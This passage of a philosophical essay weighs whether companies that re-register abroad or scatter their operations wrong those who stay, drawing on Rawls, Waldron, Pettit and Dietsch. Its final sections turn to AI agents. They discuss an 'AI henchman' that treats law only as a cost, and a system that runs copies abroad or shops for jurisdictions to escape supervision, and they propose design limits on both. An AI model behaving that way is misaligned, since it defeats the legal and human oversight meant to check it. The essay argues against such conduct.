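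A harder objection is that the letterbox company already complies with the fund's rules, which charge only companies registered in the country. Whether it free-rides depends on why the legislature wrote the rules that way. If legislators wanted to attract foreign firms, the company is accepting their offer. If they could not charge foreign firms because of a ruling like *Centros*, or never expected local firms to register abroad, the company is taking advantage of those that still pay. A company that moves its registration from Delaware to Nevada usually doesn't free-ride, because it gives up Delaware's courts when it stops paying for them.

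### The duty to support just institutions

Rawls also described a natural duty of justice, which people have even if they never consented to anything or accepted any benefit. It requires them to comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", and to help create just arrangements that do not exist yet, if doing so is not too burdensome. Deciding which institutions apply to whom is difficult.

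*Special Ties and Natural Duties* (Waldron, 1993) distinguishes insiders from outsiders. Insiders are the people whose claims an institution exists to settle fairly, as New Zealanders are for New Zealand's welfare system. They must accept the institution's supervision, while outsiders need only avoid undermining it. In 1985 French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour, and French officials then obstructed the investigation. In Waldron's view, they broke the outsider's duty, which neither consent nor fair play can explain. People owe these duties to an institution only if it is just, effective and the right one to recognise in its territory.

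A company that leaves completely becomes an outsider, but a letterbox company remains an insider for most purposes, because the home country's institutions still exist to deal fairly with its customers and workers. The letterbox company should therefore accept those institutions' supervision. But Waldron accepts that rules of private international law may decide, sometimes arbitrarily, which country's courts settle a dispute involving a foreign company. If the home country's own rules leave company law to the place of registration, a company that follows those rules is not evading the home country's law.

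The case against dispersion is stronger. Waldron borrows Kant's argument that people who cannot avoid affecting one another must enter a common legal order, since otherwise each will act on their own view of justice. That order has to grow as people deal with each other over longer distances. A company hinders this growth when it splits itself up so that no authority can settle disputes about the whole business. Under the second part of Rawls's duty, the company should help establish such an authority if the burden is small, for example by letting one authority see all its records.

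Course notes from Pomona College object that Waldron's argument looks circular, because states decide who counts as an insider and then demand obedience from the people they have included. Waldron can reply that neighbours would come into conflict over land and other resources even if no state had drawn a border, so they need a common authority. This reply works well for a factory and its neighbours. For an online adviser, the customers' location can serve the same purpose as physical proximity, because most disputes will arise there.

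### Could every company do the same?

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. The letterbox company's principle is to register abroad, avoid paying into the fund, and keep the extra sales the fund brings. If every company did this, the fund would close and the extra sales would disappear, so the principle defeats itself. A company that leaves a country completely because its rules are unsuitable does not depend on other companies staying. Dispersion probably fails the test, because a pension adviser needs customers' trust and few people would trust advisers if no authority could check any of them.

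A company can't pass Kant's test by narrowing its principle to firms with exactly 37 employees, because it would leave even if it had 38, so the number is not part of its real reason. A better objection is that the test also condemns harmless plans, such as setting out at 5 a.m. to avoid traffic, which depends on other drivers not doing the same. A good reply is that other drivers give up nothing for the early driver's benefit, while other companies pay for the fund. But this reply relies on the principle of fair play, so Kant's test adds little independent support.

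### Power without a check

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider that person's interests. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time.

A full departure ends the company's power over the customers and workers it leaves, but a letterbox departure may increase its owners' power. If the new company law lets a controlling owner take assets out at the creditors' expense, the creditors are worse off in Pettit's sense, because they are exposed to that power even if the owner never uses it. Customers of a dispersed pension adviser are likewise at its mercy even if its advice is excellent, because no authority could discover whether it had become biased. This exposure is the clearest argument against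 dispersion, since it exists before anyone loses money.

Being able to switch to another adviser protects customers only if they can recognise bad advice. A stronger defence of the company is that states also dominate people, and do so more easily when nobody can leave. Pettit answers that citizens need ways to contest what their government does, such as courts and elections. Exit can help where these fail, but the threat of exit also gives companies influence that most voters lack.

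### Tax competition and self-government

Peter Dietsch's *Catching Capital* (2015) argues that competition between countries for mobile capital undermines their self-government. In the earlier article, Dietsch and Rixen hold that each country should choose the size of its public budget and how much to redistribute. Between 1975 and 2010, the average headline corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from 50% to 25.7%. Corporate tax revenue held steady at about 2.5% of GDP because governments taxed a broader range of profits. Rich countries therefore mainly lost control over who pays, while developing countries also lost revenue.

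The first of Dietsch and Rixen's two principles is that people and companies should pay tax where they are members, meaning where they benefit from public services. Membership can be partial, so a dispersed company would owe each country tax on the share of its business done there. This principle rules out shifting profits on paper while the activity stays in place. It does not rule out leaving entirely, because the company then pays tax where it receives services.

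Under the second principle, which limits governments, a tax policy is illegitimate if a government adopts it to attract foreign capital and the policy also reduces countries' overall ability to make their own fiscal choices. England may therefore keep taxes low because its voters want a small state, even if Swedish companies move there as a result. Ireland's low corporate tax rate is more suspect because the government used it to draw in foreign companies. Belgium could build good infrastructure to attract business, since its neighbours might copy it and all of them could gain.

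Some scholars think governments cut taxes on capital because their ideas changed, not in response to other countries. Dietsch and Rixen accept that domestic reasons played a part but maintain that tax competition explains much of the change. A larger problem is that they assume, for simplicity, that governments do exactly what citizens want, which they admit is unrealistic. If a small group controls a government, protecting its freedom to tax may mainly protect that group.

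### Exit as protection against bad government

Exit has often protected people from rulers who would not listen. Montesquieu observed in the 18th century that bills of exchange, a way of transferring money on paper, had let merchants move their wealth out of reach of princes who might seize it. Those merchants had good reason to disperse their wealth. The case against dispersion depends on institutions being reasonably just, so it does not apply to a newspaper that keeps its servers and money abroad to survive a dictatorship.

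Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) compares leaving an organisation (exit) with complaining to it (voice). Both can warn the organisation that it is getting worse, but Hirschman also found that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed poor despite competition from trucks because the customers most likely to complain had switched. Companies that leave a jurisdiction may likewise take away the money and expertise that could have improved a bad law. Hirschman's argument therefore supports exit only where those who remain can still make themselves heard, or where complaining was useless anyway.

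Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argues that because people disagree deeply about justice, no authority should impose one view of it on everyone. A free society consists of many associations that tolerate one another, the state being only one of them, and its basic freedom is the freedom to leave them. This view supports full departure and gives some support to the other two, since it does not require a single authority to govern everything.

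The main objection is that a company's exit affects people outside the association. An injured customer did not join the company and may never have heard of the country where it is registered. Kukathas can reply that associations still need some way to settle disputes with outsiders. But this reply counts against dispersion, which makes such disputes harder to settle.

### When harmless exits add up

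Suppose the compensation fund needs at least $8 million a year, or 800 contributors, to pay its claims. It starts with 1,000. The first 200 departures do no damage, but the 201st forces the fund to close. Everyone then loses, including the companies that left, because customers no longer trust small firms. Yet each company could truthfully have said that its own departure would almost certainly make no difference.

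One response is to count the risk. Suppose closing the fund would cost everyone else $30 million a year. If a company has no idea how many of the other 999 will leave, and every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its departure closes the fund:

expected harm = 1/1,000 × $30 million = $30,000

The expected harm is three times the $10,000 the company saves, so leaving is hard to justify. But if the company knows that only 20 others will leave, the expected harm is zero. Under a rule based on risk, all 21 could leave, but the 201st to leave would be at fault for doing exactly what the previous 200 did.

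Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference on its own. The principle of fair play leads to a similar conclusion more directly, because each letterbox company wrongs those that still pay, whether or not the fund survives. A constraint on single acts can therefore cover much of the problem, but Nozick's side constraints cannot, because no single departure violates anyone's rights.

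However, the constraint weakens as more companies leave, because fair play does not require a company to keep paying into a scheme that most others have abandoned. *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* argues that Rawls's duty also becomes less demanding as non-compliance makes society more unjust. Companies' moral restraint is therefore least reliable when the rule is closest to collapse.

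A legislature can fix the problem by charging every company that has customers in the country. Dietsch and Rixen also look mainly to institutions, proposing an international tax organisation modelled on the World Trade Organization. Companies would still have duties under this approach. For example, a company that left because staying had become pointless could be wrong to lobby against a rule that would make every company pay.

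### Does a company have a right to leave?

The right to leave a country protects a person's life, conscience and relationships. A company has none of these, so any moral right it has must come from the people it serves. Those people can usually leave without the company. A shareholder who dislikes Danish law can sell the shares, and a director can resign and move abroad. Re-registering the company abroad is a useful legal power, but a state that restricts it does not stop these people from leaving.

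Some companies have a stronger claim to leave a jurisdiction because people's freedom depends on them. Journalists who flee a dictatorship may need to take their newspaper's name, archive and bank account. A holding company that re-registers to weaken its creditors' protection cannot use the same argument. A memberless entity has an even weaker claim, because it has no owners whose freedom of association it could represent. Its customers or founder might have an interest in its survival, but protecting that interest would rarely require the entity to escape a just law.

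Hart argued in 1955 that if there are any moral rights, adult humans capable of choice have an equal right to be free. An AI system may also be capable of choice in some sense, so someone might call it arbitrary to limit the right to humans. *Hart on Natural Rights* (2009) objects that Hart's thesis depends on a particular moral position, so it cannot settle who has rights without further argument.

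Even if an AI system had morally important interests, it would not necessarily be free to choose which laws govern it. A refugee gives up a home to escape a government, whereas a program can gain the protection of leaving without giving anything up, by running a copy abroad while the original keeps trading at home. A right to escape mistreatment might let such a system move out of a cruel owner's reach, but it would not entitle the system to sell pension advice without supervision.

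### An AI agent that can choose its law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. It proposes giving agents legal duties without legal rights, so an agent could be obliged to obey the law even if it had no right to leave the jurisdiction. It compares this with company law, which grants charters only for lawful purposes and treats deliberate lawbreaking by directors as a breach of their duty to the company.

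The alternative to a law-following agent is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. In an 1897 essay, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a similar "bad man" who cares about the law only as a prediction of what will happen to him. A law-following agent should behave as if it took what Hart called the internal point of view, treating a legal rule as a standard for its conduct.

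The proposal leaves open which laws an agent must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize constitutional law, central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, but do not discuss an agent that can choose its country. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, leaves the same question open because it requires compliance only with "some defined set" of human rules.

On the narrowest reading, the agent must obey whatever laws apply after it has moved. The dispersed pension adviser meets this requirement because it breaks no law anywhere. An agent could weigh the burden of each new rule against the benefits of staying, and leave whenever the burden became too great. It would then obey every law that applied to it while choosing among laws much as the bad man would.

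That reading is too weak, but banning moves altogether would go too far. The law itself lets companies change where they are registered, and a family that moves to a country with lower taxes can respect the laws of both countries. Designers could instead restrict how the agent uses its freedom to move. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent unsure of the law could predict how a court would rule, ignoring its ability to bribe judges or hide evidence. Designers could extend this by having the agent also ignore its ability to pick a friendlier court or move its assets before judgment.

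*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the further problem of how an AI system could follow the spirit of the law as well as its wording. This is especially hard for an agent choosing between two countries whose laws have different aims. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that an agent acting on its own unorthodox reading of the law could threaten the legal order. A specific rule would therefore be safer than a general instruction to respect the law's spirit. The rule could, for example, require the agent to refuse any structure in which no authority can examine the whole business.

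The second problem is that acts that are harmless when humans do them may become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. If 300 of the 1,000 companies in the example shared a model and re-registered within an hour of a vote to raise the contribution, the fund would close before the legislature could respond. Requiring a human owner to approve each re-registration would slow this down. A memberless entity has no owner, so its founding agreement would have to name an outside authority that must consent before it moves.
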